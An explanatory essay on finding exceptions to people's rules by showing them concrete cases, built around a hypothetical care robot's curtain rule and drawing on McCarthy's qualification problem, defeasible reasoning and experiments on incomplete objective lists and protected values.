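# Finding the exceptions to a rule by showing people concrete cases

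## What does it mean to find a rule's exceptions through cases?

Finding exceptions through cases is a way of making a person's rule more precise. The person states the rule in general terms. An interviewer then describes specific situations in which the rule would apply, and the person judges what should happen in each. If a judgement conflicts with the rule, the person has found an exception that the first wording left out. The method is useful when ordinary people say what a machine must always or never do, and somebody has to turn their words into instructions that the machine will follow literally.

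*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical care robot that helps a person dress at home. The robot has cameras, understands speech, and can work the lights and curtains. One of the first rules for the robot is that it should open the curtains when the user tells it to. The rule is based on respect for the user's autonomy.

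If the woman who lives with this robot is asked whether it should ever disobey her instruction to open the curtains, she may be unable to think of an occasion. A concrete case could help her find one. If she has just washed and is naked, the window faces the street, and she asks the robot to open the curtains out of habit, she might say that it should refuse and tell her why. If she is then told that the robot's refusal leaves her severely distressed, even with the explanation, she may decide that it should open the curtains after all. Townsend and colleagues reached both exceptions by working through the principles at stake and report no interviews with residents, so this conversation illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

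Her opening statement is a *rule*, a general statement of what someone or something must or must not do when a condition holds. Being undressed is an *exception*, a condition under which the rule's author accepts that the robot should not follow it. Her acceptance is part of the definition, so if an engineer thinks the robot should also refuse during a heatwave to keep the room cool, that is only the engineer's opinion unless the resident agrees. Distress is an exception to the exception, so it makes the original rule apply again. A rule that holds by default and gives way when an exception applies is a *defeasible rule*.

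Each situation the interviewer describes is a *case*, a short, concrete description for her to judge, and her judgement is a *verdict*. *Unaided listing* means naming exceptions from memory, without a case or checklist. *Recognition* means accepting as relevant something she did not produce herself, as she does when she hears about the undressed woman at the window. The method depends on a gap between unaided listing and recognition, and experimenters have measured its size.

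The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea of a defeasible rule to Aristotle, who thought that everyday generalisations hold only "for the most part". At a meeting in 1949, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim that a contract exists can fail even when the facts satisfy the standard definition of a contract, because some further circumstance defeats it. *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (Loui, 1995) credits Hart's paper with perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility and with introducing the term. According to Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Hart also held that a legal rule can bind even though nobody can state all its exceptions. On that view, the resident's rule has force even if she never finishes qualifying it.

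### The qualification problem

Even a more patient resident could not write down the complete list. In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy explained why such lists do not end, though he was concerned with another kind of rule. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wanted a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. To deduce that it could cross a river in a rowboat, the program would need a rule about when rowboats work. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Someone could keep adding conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and a reader would still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, which in its general form is that no finite list states every condition under which an ordinary rule fails.

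In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy makes the same point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. Nobody mentioned a bridge or ruled one out. When told there are no bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. After hearing the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Rewording the puzzle to exclude one objection still leaves room for others.

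McCarthy thinks people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before possibilities like sea monsters occur to them, let alone the probabilities. He therefore rejects the explanation that people leave sea monsters out because they are too improbable to mention. Something similar is plausible for the resident. It may not have occurred to her that she could ask for the curtains while undressed, so she need not have weighed the chance and dismissed it as small.

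McCarthy's remedy let a program act on an incomplete list. The program's rule becomes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts imply. If its facts imply no obstacle, such as a missing oar, it concludes that the boat is usable. If someone then adds that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic does not permit that withdrawal because it is monotonic, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Reasoning with defeasible rules lacks this property, so logicians call it non-monotonic.

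McCarthy acknowledges limits to this remedy. Read strictly, "the boat works unless something prevents it" conveys no information, because it means only that the boat works unless it doesn't. It is useful because it suggests a plan. The conclusion is also correct only if the facts include everything relevant. A curtain robot that reasoned this way would find no obstacle to opening the curtains if nothing in its memory connected them with someone being undressed. McCarthy's logic gives a machine a sensible way to proceed with a short list of exceptions, but someone else still has to find the missing ones.

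A rule about rowboats concerns whether an action will succeed, whereas the curtain rule concerns whether it ought to happen, but both have the same problem. Townsend and colleagues argue that a principle that covered every possible circumstance would be too long for anyone to use or learn, and they quote the philosopher John Horty on fully qualified rules: "No satisfactory rule of this form has ever been displayed." Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge disagree. As Townsend and colleagues describe their position, a moral principle can be complete if it refers to all the relevant defeating considerations together, instead of listing them one at a time. They may be right about morality, but a robot can't use the rule "Open the curtains unless some consideration defeats the request" until someone tells it which considerations to look for.

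Incomplete rules do less harm when people follow them. Townsend and colleagues observe that a human carer naturally asks permission, closes the curtains before dressing someone and makes sure that the room is warm enough. A robot that follows its rules as written lacks this background knowledge. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translated the curtain rule into a formal language, in which a robot derives an obligation to open the curtains when it senses the request and senses that the user is dressed. Without the exceptions, the request alone produces the obligation, so the robot would open the curtains even if its cameras registered that the user was undressed.

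Written exceptions are incomplete in the same way. Another sample rule from Townsend and colleagues requires the robot to close the curtains when it dresses the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. But if there is a tower block opposite, its residents may still be able to see in.

### The basic procedure

The alternative to asking for the whole list is to ask about one situation at a time. In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

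1. **State the rule.** The resident says that the robot must open the curtains whenever she asks.
2. **Show a case.** The interviewer describes a situation in which the rule applies, in enough detail for her to picture it: she has no clothes on and the window faces the street.
3. **Take a verdict and a reason.** She says what the robot should do, and why.
4. **Revise the rule.** If the verdict contradicts the rule and she stands by it, the interviewer writes in the exception, reads the new wording back to her and returns to the second step.

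Two rounds produce this rule: the robot opens the curtains when the resident asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Townsend and colleagues end with essentially this wording, and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) still uses it as an example, with both exceptions.

The second case arises only because of the first exception. Under the original rule the robot never refuses, so she can't be upset by a refusal. Townsend and colleagues allow for this in their process, which starts from general principles such as privacy and autonomy and checks every refined rule for new problems. They also record how each change affects the principles. In their assessment, refusing an undressed user supports privacy and explainability but somewhat harms her autonomy and psychological health. Giving way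 when she is highly distressed supports her autonomy and psychological health but reduces her privacy.

In the third step, the interviewer asks for a reason because people can reach the same verdict on different grounds. Townsend and colleagues mention a further case in which it is night, the lights are off, and the robot can open the curtains for an undressed user without exposing her to anyone. The verdict is "open", as it was in the case of distress, but the two cases involve different kinds of defeating reason, which the philosopher John Pollock distinguished and the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite conclusion. Distress is a rebutting defeater because it outweighs the user's privacy, which still counts against opening the curtains. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the usual link between a reason and its conclusion. Darkness does this because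 being undressed is a reason to keep the curtains closed only while somebody might see in. If a lamp then comes on, the robot should close the curtains again in the case of darkness, but perhaps not in the case of distress. An interviewer who wrote down only the verdicts could not tell the two cases apart.

Revising the wording helps only if the robot can detect the new condition. Townsend and colleagues note that a rule about emotions is not useful for a machine that cannot recognise them, but they add that searching for rules may show that the machine needs a new capability. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that can tell when a patient is unwell and so should also have some way to summon help. Even if "highly distressed" captures what the resident meant, somebody must still decide what counts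 as distress and how the robot will sense it.

Several fields arrived at the procedure independently. Builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions using stored rules, turned to cases because specialists struggled to state what they knew. Requirements engineers, who establish what a system must do before anyone builds it, walk people through scenarios, which are cases told as a sequence of events. Decision analysts, who help people think through difficult choices, found that clients gave incomplete lists when asked what mattered to them. More recently, researchers have had language models conduct the interview and write the cases.

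All of them face the problem of *coverage*, which is the proportion of the exceptions a person would accept that have been found by an elicitation. The resident's two cases yielded two exceptions, but we can't tell from this how many remain, and the qualification problem means that nobody has a full list to compare them against. Townsend and colleagues accept that one cannot be sure of having found every defeater. They would stop when it is reasonably obvious that further refinement adds nothing relevant, or when more work would no longer raise anyone's confidence in the rule. People have to judge when they have reached that point, and they may stop because they can't think of any more exceptions, even though some remain.

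Showing more cases is the natural response, but it risks *leading*, which means influencing the verdict through the choice, wording or order of the cases, or through the answers on offer. Before the resident answers, an interviewer can make refusal sound right by mentioning passers-by stopping to stare, or make giving way sound right by dwelling on her tears. The resident may agree each time, and the robot would then follow the interviewer's opinion of privacy while everyone involved believed it was the resident's.

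## How much do people leave out when asked for a list?

When people list their objectives for a decision (the things they want it to achieve), they leave out about half of the ones they accept as relevant once somebody points them out. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) measured this in experiments with business students. Nobody seems to have measured the same gap for exceptions to rules, so the relevance of this result depends on how sound it is and how well it carries over to exceptions.

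In the first study, MBA students imagined that they were choosing where to take an MBA. Each student wrote down every objective relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines. The next page had a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, which the researchers had compiled by brainstorming and talking to former students. The student ticked every item that mattered to her, then matched the entries on her own list to the ticked items that meant the same thing. The researchers called a ticked item *self-generated* if it matched an entry on her own list and *recognised* if it did not.

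The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 items on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6. When the students ranked their top ten objectives, 10% had failed to think of the one they ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. All of them had already chosen an MBA programme in real life, so the decision was not new to them.

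Stopping too soon doesn't seem to explain why the students left items out. If it did, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but Bond and colleagues found a slightly positive correlation between the length of a student's list and the number of new items they recognised (0.18, not statistically significant). Almost all the students had also written down objectives that they later left out of their top ten, which suggests that they had not stopped after listing the essentials.

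Two more studies gave nearly the same result:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme | MBA programme | Summer internship |
| People with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items ticked (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed at least one of own top five | 71% | 79% | No ranking |

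In Study 3, Bond and colleagues gave people more time. They asked students who were applying for summer internships, and had not yet accepted one, to think about their objectives repeatedly over a week. They encouraged the students to consult other people and sent a reminder after about three days. The students still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. The study had no comparison group that had to answer at once, so the extra time may have helped a little.

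### Do people tick whatever they see?

Students might tick an objective on a list just because it sounds sensible. If a student ticked "diversity of students/faculty" because she felt it should matter to her, the researchers would count it as an objective she had forgotten. But students left about half of the items blank in every study. Bond and colleagues also argue that people had little reason to pad their answers, since they answered anonymously, and that they were unlikely to rate items they had ticked for show as highly important. The last argument depends on the importance scores, which the researchers checked in two ways.

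The first check was to delay the ranking. In Study 1, students ranked the items straight after matching them, when they knew which ones were their own. They might have favoured those to look competent, or overrated the recognised items because the exercise had drawn attention to them. In Study 2, executive MBA students circled their ten most important items during the session and ranked them by e-mail about a week later, when they were less likely to remember where each item had come from. Self-generated items received an average rank of 5.1 and recognised items 5.8, where 1 is the most important. This time 35% had missed the objective they ranked first. But the delay could reduce bias only in how students ranked the ten items, because they had chosen them during the session.

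Study 3 added a *foil*, an item that people ought to reject. About five days after ticking the master list, students rated how important each of their ticked objectives was, from 1 to 9. Bond and colleagues included a "bogus objective", the chance to mentor other employees, which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned. They also had everyone rate a baseline objective, improving one's communication skills, which only five students had ticked on the master list. The bogus objective scored 2.9 and the baseline 4.7, so the students were evidently not giving high marks to everything. Recognised objectives averaged 6.8, about two points above the baseline and not far below the 7.4 for self-generated ones.

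These scores don't show how freely the students had ticked items in the first place, because the foil appeared only at the rating stage. If mentoring had been on the master list, the researchers could have counted how many students ticked it. Ticking irrelevant items would inflate the share of objectives that the unaided lists seemed to miss. In Study 3, a typical student had not thought of about 22 of the items, and she ticked 7.9 of them. If students tick one in ten of the items that don't matter to them, about 6.3 of those ticks are genuine, and the unaided lists missed 48% of the relevant objectives instead of 54%. If they tick one in five, the lists missed 39%. Irrelevant ticks could account for the whole gap only if students ticked more than a third of the irrelevant items and then, days later, rated them almost as highly as the objectives they had listed themselves.

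A foil cannot show whether a student cared about an objective before she read it. She may have started wanting a structured training programme only when she saw it on the list. That would spoil a measurement of memory, but it matters less when writing a rule, because an exception counts if the rule's author accepts it.

Other errors make the gap look too small. Bond and colleagues accepted the students' own matches, and some were generous. For example, one student matched having a multicultural group of coworkers to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". A stricter judge would have counted more items as missed. But the researchers also left out objectives that students had listed but that were not on the master list, an average of 1.8 per student in Study 1. Counting them lowers the share missed in that study from 56% to 49%. The master list was incomplete, so there may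 have been further objectives that neither the student nor the researchers thought of. "About half" is a fair summary, but only of what people missed from a particular list.

Keeney had seen a similar shortfall at Seagate Software, which its parent company had assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. In 1995 he began helping the company work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each one a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had supplied 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had supplied more than half. The managers endorsed the combined list as a group, so we don't know that each of them would have ticked all 39, but the example shows how much other people's lists can add to one person's, even when everyone is knowledgeable and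 has had help.

### People who say there are no exceptions

A person can list her objectives by asking herself what she wants, but to list exceptions to her own rule, she has to imagine situations in which she would want someone to break it. She may resist doing so because she has just said that the rule holds. People might therefore leave out more when listing exceptions than when listing objectives, though we can't tell from the studies of objectives.

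The closest experiments on rules concern people who claim that a rule has no exceptions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied *protected values*, which are values that people say they would not give up for any benefit. For example, someone with a protected value for old-growth forests says that nothing could justify cutting one down. Such answers are a problem for cost-benefit analysis, because one person's infinite value outweighs everyone else's finite ones. Baron and Leshner suspected that many of these claims were overgeneralisations, like agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of counterexamples.

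In the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, among them buying clothes made with child labour and building a water system with pipes that contain lead. For each action, the student said either that it was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits, or that some benefit could be great enough. Students chose "never" 57% of the time. Leshner then asked them to try to think of a benefit that would make each action they had ruled out acceptable, and they found one 53% of the time. That rate ranged from 39% for the lead pipes to 79% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins.

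So in about half of the instances where a student had said there were no exceptions, the student found one after a single request to try again. The students were still working from memory, so this differs from the comparison that Bond and colleagues made, which involved showing people counterexamples. Showing the students concrete cases might have revealed exceptions that they could not find even on the second attempt.

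On average, students changed their minds after only 23% of the counterexamples they found, which amounted to 10% of all their "never" answers. Baron and Leshner's second experiment, with 50 people online, offered more ways to explain a "never" answer. People could say that exceptions are imaginable but never happen in the real world, or that they do happen but people can't identify them reliably enough to act on them. Few chose these answers (7% and 9% of the time). They more often (28%) said that the action is unacceptable as a general rule but that we should make exceptions if we are sure enough. People who choose this answer are describing a defeasible rule, which they can't express if an interviewer offers only "never" and "sometimes". Even with all these options, people said 38% of the time that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable.

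The third experiment gives some evidence that people weren't changing their answers only because the researchers seemed to want it. People who had ruled an action out had to try to describe a specific real-world case in which it would be acceptable, and they managed it 34% of the time. They dropped their objection to 40% of the actions for which they found a case, compared with 5% of those for which they found none, although they had received the same encouragement for both. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because people became stricter about some of the actions that nobody had challenged.

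In the fourth experiment, 63 people answered questions about eight actions twice. Between the two rounds, some of them had to think of counterexamples for only four of the eight. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those four and went from 46% to 47% on the other four. People who had just found that one "never" was too strong did not go on to check the others. If the resident with the care robot admits an exception to her rule about curtains, an interviewer shouldn't expect her to reconsider her rule about medicines without being asked.

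Across the whole experiment, people found counterexamples to about two-thirds of the absolute answers that the researchers challenged, but in about half of those cases they kept the absolute answer anyway. Most of the counterexamples involved giving up some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as sacrificing some lives to save more. Baron and Leshner note that their earlier questions may have prompted these counterexamples by asking about that kind of trade.

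### When people judge specific cases

Two further experiments by Baron and Leshner did show people concrete cases. In one, 49 people acted as a regulator deciding whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat. Each case combined a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, with a harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, and the probability of each varied. After judging a set of cases, each person chose general statements about that combination of harm and benefit. Some said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then. Yet these people had approved it in 43% of the cases where the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they had approved it in about 8%.

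Participants may have treated a one-in-ten-million chance of harm as zero, in which case they were not knowingly breaking their rule. Baron and Leshner therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability in their last experiment, which covered ten issues, including racial discrimination and the loss of a language. The amount affected verdicts even among people with protected values, who usually claim that it makes no difference. The researchers detected no difference between its effect on protected values and on ordinary ones. When there was a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance of harm, people accepted the action more than half the time, even on issues where they had said that no risk was allowable. A person who says "never" may mean "never at any risk worth worrying about", and only cases with different levels of risk will show where her limit is.

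Surveys about real policies show a similar split between general statements and specific verdicts. In *Assessing Public Support For Three-Strikes-And-You're-Out Laws*, Applegate, Cullen and colleagues asked the public about laws that impose very long sentences for a third serious offence. Support was high when the question was broad and fell sharply when people considered specific situations. But a split like this does not always mean that people have overlooked exceptions. Baron and Leshner discuss an American survey by McClosky and Brill in which 89% endorsed free speech for all, whatever their views, while 29% would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. They observe that someone can consistently hold both opinions if she thinks free speech doesn't include a right to airtime. This is why they had people supply their own counterexamples in the earlier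 experiments, because a person who produces the example herself must see that it conflicts with what she said.

People can also accept a universal statement while knowing that it has exceptions. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, describe experiments in which Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg asked adults to judge sentences such as "All ducks lay eggs". On 40% of trials, people accepted the sentence and then, in a later test, correctly said that only one sex has the property. When they took the test first, the figure fell to 19%. As with the protected values, the reminder did not make people more careful about other cases. Their acceptance of other false universals, such as "All tigers are striped", rose from 70% to 90%. Lerner and Leslie argue that people make the same mistake with moral rules. When asked whether lying is always wrong, they overlook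 the "always" and judge the looser claim that lying is wrong. This is an extrapolation from sentences about ducks and tigers, but if they are right, people already know some of the exceptions they leave out when they state a rule.

As of October 2026 there seems to be no published experiment that compares the two methods directly, by having people list every exception they can think of to a rule of their own and then judge cases that contain others. Such an experiment would need to include foils in the cases, meaning details that should not change the verdict, to measure how readily people accept any exception put to them. It would also need a group that judges the cases without stating the rule first. In Baron and Leshner's last experiment, half of the participants made their general statements first and half judged the cases first. On issues where they held protected values, those who began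 with the cases accepted 36% of the harmful actions, compared with 18% for those who began with the general statements. Baron and Leshner find the difference hard to interpret, but suggest that people who had already stated their values tried to stay consistent with them. The resident who begins by saying that the robot must always obey her about the curtains may be under the same pressure, and might admit fewer exceptions than if the interviewer had started with the cases.

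## Why does a case bring out what a list misses?

The resident with the care robot might leave an exception off her list for several reasons. She may know the exception but fail to recall it. Suppose her daughter works nights and sometimes sleeps on the sofa in the morning. The resident has kept the curtains closed for her many times, but doesn't think of her when the interviewer asks whether the robot should ever refuse to open them. The resident may also search too narrowly, thinking of people looking in from the street, then the neighbours opposite and the window cleaner, but never the people inside the room. Or she may not have formed a view yet. The interviewer describes the robot holding her up as she gets out of her chair, and asks whether it should let go of her to open the curtains. She has never lived with a robot or considered this before, so she works out her answer on the spot.

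Anyone planning an interview needs to know which of these is happening, because cases take time to write and judge. If the exception is already in her memory, a cheaper prompt might bring it out just as well. If she has yet to decide it, a reminder has nothing to find. The explanations make different predictions:

| | Failed retrieval | Narrow search | Judgement on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she hears the case, the exception is | in her memory | under a topic she hasn't considered | undecided |
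| More time should help | if she keeps trying | only if she changes topic | only if she invents the situation herself |
| The name of a category should help | somewhat | most | very little |
| A case helps because it gives her | a reminder | a new topic | something specific to judge |

### Knowing an exception but not thinking of it

Psychologists use *recall* to mean producing an item from memory, which is usually harder than recognizing it. To recall something, a person needs a *cue*, a detail that helps bring it to mind.

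Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, used memory research to explain the incomplete lists they had found two years earlier. They cite an experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone in which people recalled more words from a list when given the names of the categories the words belonged to. In another experiment, Tulving had two groups learn 36 words. One group reread the words before each attempt to recall them, while the other made three attempts between readings. Both groups learned the list in about the same time, partly because people recalled many words on a later attempt, without help, that they had missed at first.

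In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out the principle of *encoding specificity*, which holds that a cue helps a person remember something only if it matches what they stored when they formed the memory. In their experiments, people studied words that each appeared beside a weakly related cue word. Later, they free-associated to other words that were more closely related to the studied ones. They produced many of the studied words this way, but often failed to recognise them. When they saw the original cue words again, they recalled many of the words they had failed to recognise. A less obvious prompt can therefore help people remember something that a more obvious one didn't.

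The resident remembers someone asleep on a sofa in a bright room. If encoding specificity applies to her, a case that describes such a scene should bring out her exception about her daughter better than the heading "The comfort of other people", even though that heading is a sensible one. This prediction extrapolates from experiments with word lists. Bond and colleagues point out that most of the memory experiments use lists that people have only just learned, whereas a person listing her objectives may have to construct some from general knowledge.

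Experiments on cause and effect come closer to rules and exceptions. One such rule is that if someone turns the ignition key, the car starts. Told that someone has turned the key, most people conclude that the car will start, but they become less sure if they think of a flat battery or an empty tank. These are *disabling conditions*, circumstances that stop a cause from having its usual effect. In *Conditional reasoning and causation*, Cummins and colleagues (1991) had one group of people write down disabling conditions for a set of rules, to find out which rules had many and which had few. A second group, who judged conclusions drawn from the rules, were less willing to accept a conclusion when the rule had many disabling conditions, although nobody had mentioned any to them.

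A later experiment counted disabling conditions person by person. Twenty psychology students had a minute and a half per rule to write down everything that could stop each of 20 everyday causes from having its effect. About a month later, 19 of them rated how confidently they would draw conclusions from 16 of the rules. A student's confidence in a conclusion fell steadily with each disabling condition she had listed for the rule, rather than collapsing at the first. In a companion experiment, 86 students read between zero and four disabling conditions for each rule, and each additional one again lowered their confidence. People thus gave weight to exceptions they read as well as to those they thought of themselves, as an interviewer who supplies a case hopes they will.

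These results support part of the retrieval explanation. People store exceptions to ordinary rules, and the exceptions they know about seem to affect their judgements even when nobody asks for a list. But the students in the month-long experiment may have given their ratings without searching their memories, based only on a sense that some causes are less reliable than others. The researchers also didn't check whether students would accept, in a concrete case, disabling conditions they had failed to list, so we can't tell how many the students missed.

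Searching memory for exceptions also seems to take effort. In *Working memory and counterexample retrieval for causal conditionals* (2005), people with more working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, produced more counterexamples in a limited time. Asking for a list therefore tests how well someone searches as well as what she knows. If a tired older resident lists two exceptions and her daughter lists six others, they may still agree about all eight.

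### Searching too narrowly

Bond and colleagues suspected that people fail in two ways when listing their objectives. They may not think broadly enough, and so miss whole kinds of objective. For example, someone choosing a factory site might list construction time, cost and permits but overlook everything that matters after the factory opens. People may also not think deeply enough, and so miss further objectives of a kind they have already considered.

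The researchers first asked people directly why they had overlooked things that mattered to them. Ninety-four students listed what mattered to them in choosing a poster for their room, ticked the relevant items on a list of 36, and explained why their own lists had left out so many of them. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said, in effect, that they had concentrated on too few aspects, and 36% that they hadn't thought hard enough. This is weak evidence, since people who explain their own thinking may give a plausible justification instead of reporting what they actually thought.

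Bond and colleagues then reanalysed their 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories, such as the tangible benefits of an internship and the skills it develops. For each student, they ranked the categories by how many objectives she had thought of unaided. In the first study, the students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their top-ranked category and 0.58 in their bottom-ranked one. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference. They concluded that the students had concentrated on some categories and neglected others.

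The problem with this comparison is that ranking the categories creates a gap even when a student's ideas are scattered at random. Suppose she ticks 14 objectives, split 3, 3, 4 and 4 among the categories, and had thought of a random six of them herself. On average, her fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six and her emptiest about 0.6. The averages in that study were close to 14 and six, so chance alone would nearly reproduce the result. The reanalysis therefore gives little reason to believe that the students searched too narrowly.

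The three new experiments are more informative because Bond and colleagues changed the prompt and measured what people added. In the first, which 20 doctoral students completed while choosing a dissertation topic, the students listed an average of 7.25 objectives. They then saw five headings, such as personal objectives after graduating, and added 4.5 more. A little later, they ticked 21.9 objectives on a master list of 34. Their first lists accounted for 9.6 of these and the additions for another 2.9, so the headings raised the share of ticked objectives they had already listed from 44% to 57%. They rated the additions nearly as important as the objectives they had listed first (7.3 against 7.7 on a nine-point scale).

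But the students had also had a second chance to think, which might have produced the improvement even without headings. In the second experiment, Bond and colleagues gave 194 new MBA students only one chance to list their objectives for choosing a programme, and 158 completed the task correctly. One group had blank lines, another had lines under five headings, and a third had four examples to start them off: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course.

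The students with headings wrote 12.7 objectives and those with blank lines wrote 9.2, but when they saw the master list, both groups found 7.9 objectives they had missed. The headings seem to have led students to divide the same objectives more finely rather than think of new ones. Students who had seen the examples missed more, 10.8 objectives. Memory researchers call this effect *part-list cueing*, in which seeing some of the items on a list makes it harder to recall the others. Three of the four examples concerned prestige, and they may have kept students thinking about prestige.

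A case may also limit which other exceptions people think of. If an interviewer tells the resident about the passers-by and then asks for other exceptions, the resident may list more about privacy and overlook her daughter on the sofa. Nobody has tested this with exceptions, but the interviewer can avoid the risk by asking for the list before showing any cases. Bond and colleagues similarly advise people to list their own objectives before consulting anyone else's.

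In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives each for choosing an internship, then tried to add more. One group only had to review the list and add anything they had missed. The others first read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little effort. Some of these students then had to find at least three, six or nine more, while others had four categories to consider.

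| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Told that lists are usually incomplete | 2.77 | 88% |
| Told this and asked for at least three more | 3.08 | 87% |
| Told this and asked for at least six more | 3.90 | 94% |
| Told this and asked for at least nine more | 4.87 | 87% |
| Told this and given categories | 3.56 | 81% |

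The largest difference is between the first two rows. Students given a second chance added few objectives when they had no reason to think their lists were incomplete, but five times as many when told that they were. Giving them categories as well added less than one further objective, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people miss objectives more because they think they have finished than because they look in too few places.

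A student who has to find nine more objectives may pad her list. Most of the additions seem to have been genuine, since students rated their importance at 7.23 on average, against 7.28 for the objectives they had listed first. But students rated only the objectives they had ticked on the master list, so an entry that matched nothing there received no rating. In the dissertation experiment, where nobody had a target to meet, students added 4.5 entries, but these accounted for only 2.9 new items on the master list.

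An interviewer could borrow the technique by telling the resident, after she has listed two exceptions, that most people miss several, and then asking for three more. The students whom Baron and Leshner asked to reconsider a "never" found a counterexample about half the time, so a second attempt can work for exceptions too. It won't produce all of them, though. Bond and colleagues report that, even after the most successful prompts, people who saw a list of about 30 possible objectives identified many more that mattered to them.

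### Working it out on the spot

Both explanations so far assume that the person could have found the exception by thinking harder or more widely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Its makers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles and had not considered a child's electric toy car, so they had never decided whether some peace in the park mattered more than children's enjoyment of such toys. Hart argued that because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, their aims are partly unsettled. When the toy car turns up, somebody has to weigh the competing interests and choose, and the choice makes the original aim more precise.

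The resident is in the same position when she hears about the robot holding her up. She wants the robot to obey her and she doesn't want to fall, but she has never had to choose between the two in this way. If Hart is right, she can't have forgotten the exception, because it didn't exist until she gave her verdict. Hart's argument shows that a rule's author may have left a case undecided, but not how often that happens or how people reach a verdict when it does.

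Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied how people reach such verdicts about the familiar rule against cutting in line. They propose that people usually follow the rule by habit but can also reason about whether to break it. People can consider the outcome, as when someone pushes a stranger out of the path of a train. They can also consider what others would agree to. For example, it may be acceptable to take some coffee from a colleague's desk without asking if he would want to be able to do the same. One can find out what people would agree to by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act that way, a test known as *universalisation*.

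They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person judged cases in one of three settings: a deli (12 cases), a queue for a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In the deli, a customer might need a new spoon because he dropped his, want to buy another soda, or be diabetic and urgently need sugar. People said whether it was acceptable to go ahead without waiting. They also rated how much better or worse off this would make the person who cut in and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it.

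The cases differed in several ways that could affect the verdict. According to *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which describes a version of the study with 403 people and a classroom as a fourth setting, the main ones were how long the person would delay the line, how badly off he would be if he had to wait, and whether he was defeating the purpose of the line. The researchers judged the last by whether he wanted the main service people were queuing for and whether he had already waited for it once. A customer who wants a new spoon and one who wants another soda have both already waited, but only the one who wants a soda is buying something new.

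Verdicts varied widely, and no simple rule explained them. "It's acceptable if you don't want the main service" fitted some cases but not others. Of all the ratings, universalisation correlated most closely with the verdicts: the worse people thought things would be if everyone in that situation cut in, the less likely they were to allow it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) later summarised the full study, in which they used the setting, the reason for cutting in and the ratings to predict individual verdicts. Their best model was right about 79% of the time, the same as a standard machine-learning method.

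Awad and colleagues take the range of opinion on each case as a first sign that people were not just applying a rule. But when 60% of a group accept a case, some members may have a stored rule that allows it and the rest one that doesn't. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts, which made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. The researchers suggest that everyone was already considering the consequences, but the result would look the same if people had ignored them. Most people have also seen somebody ask for a new spoon, so they could have remembered what usually happens.

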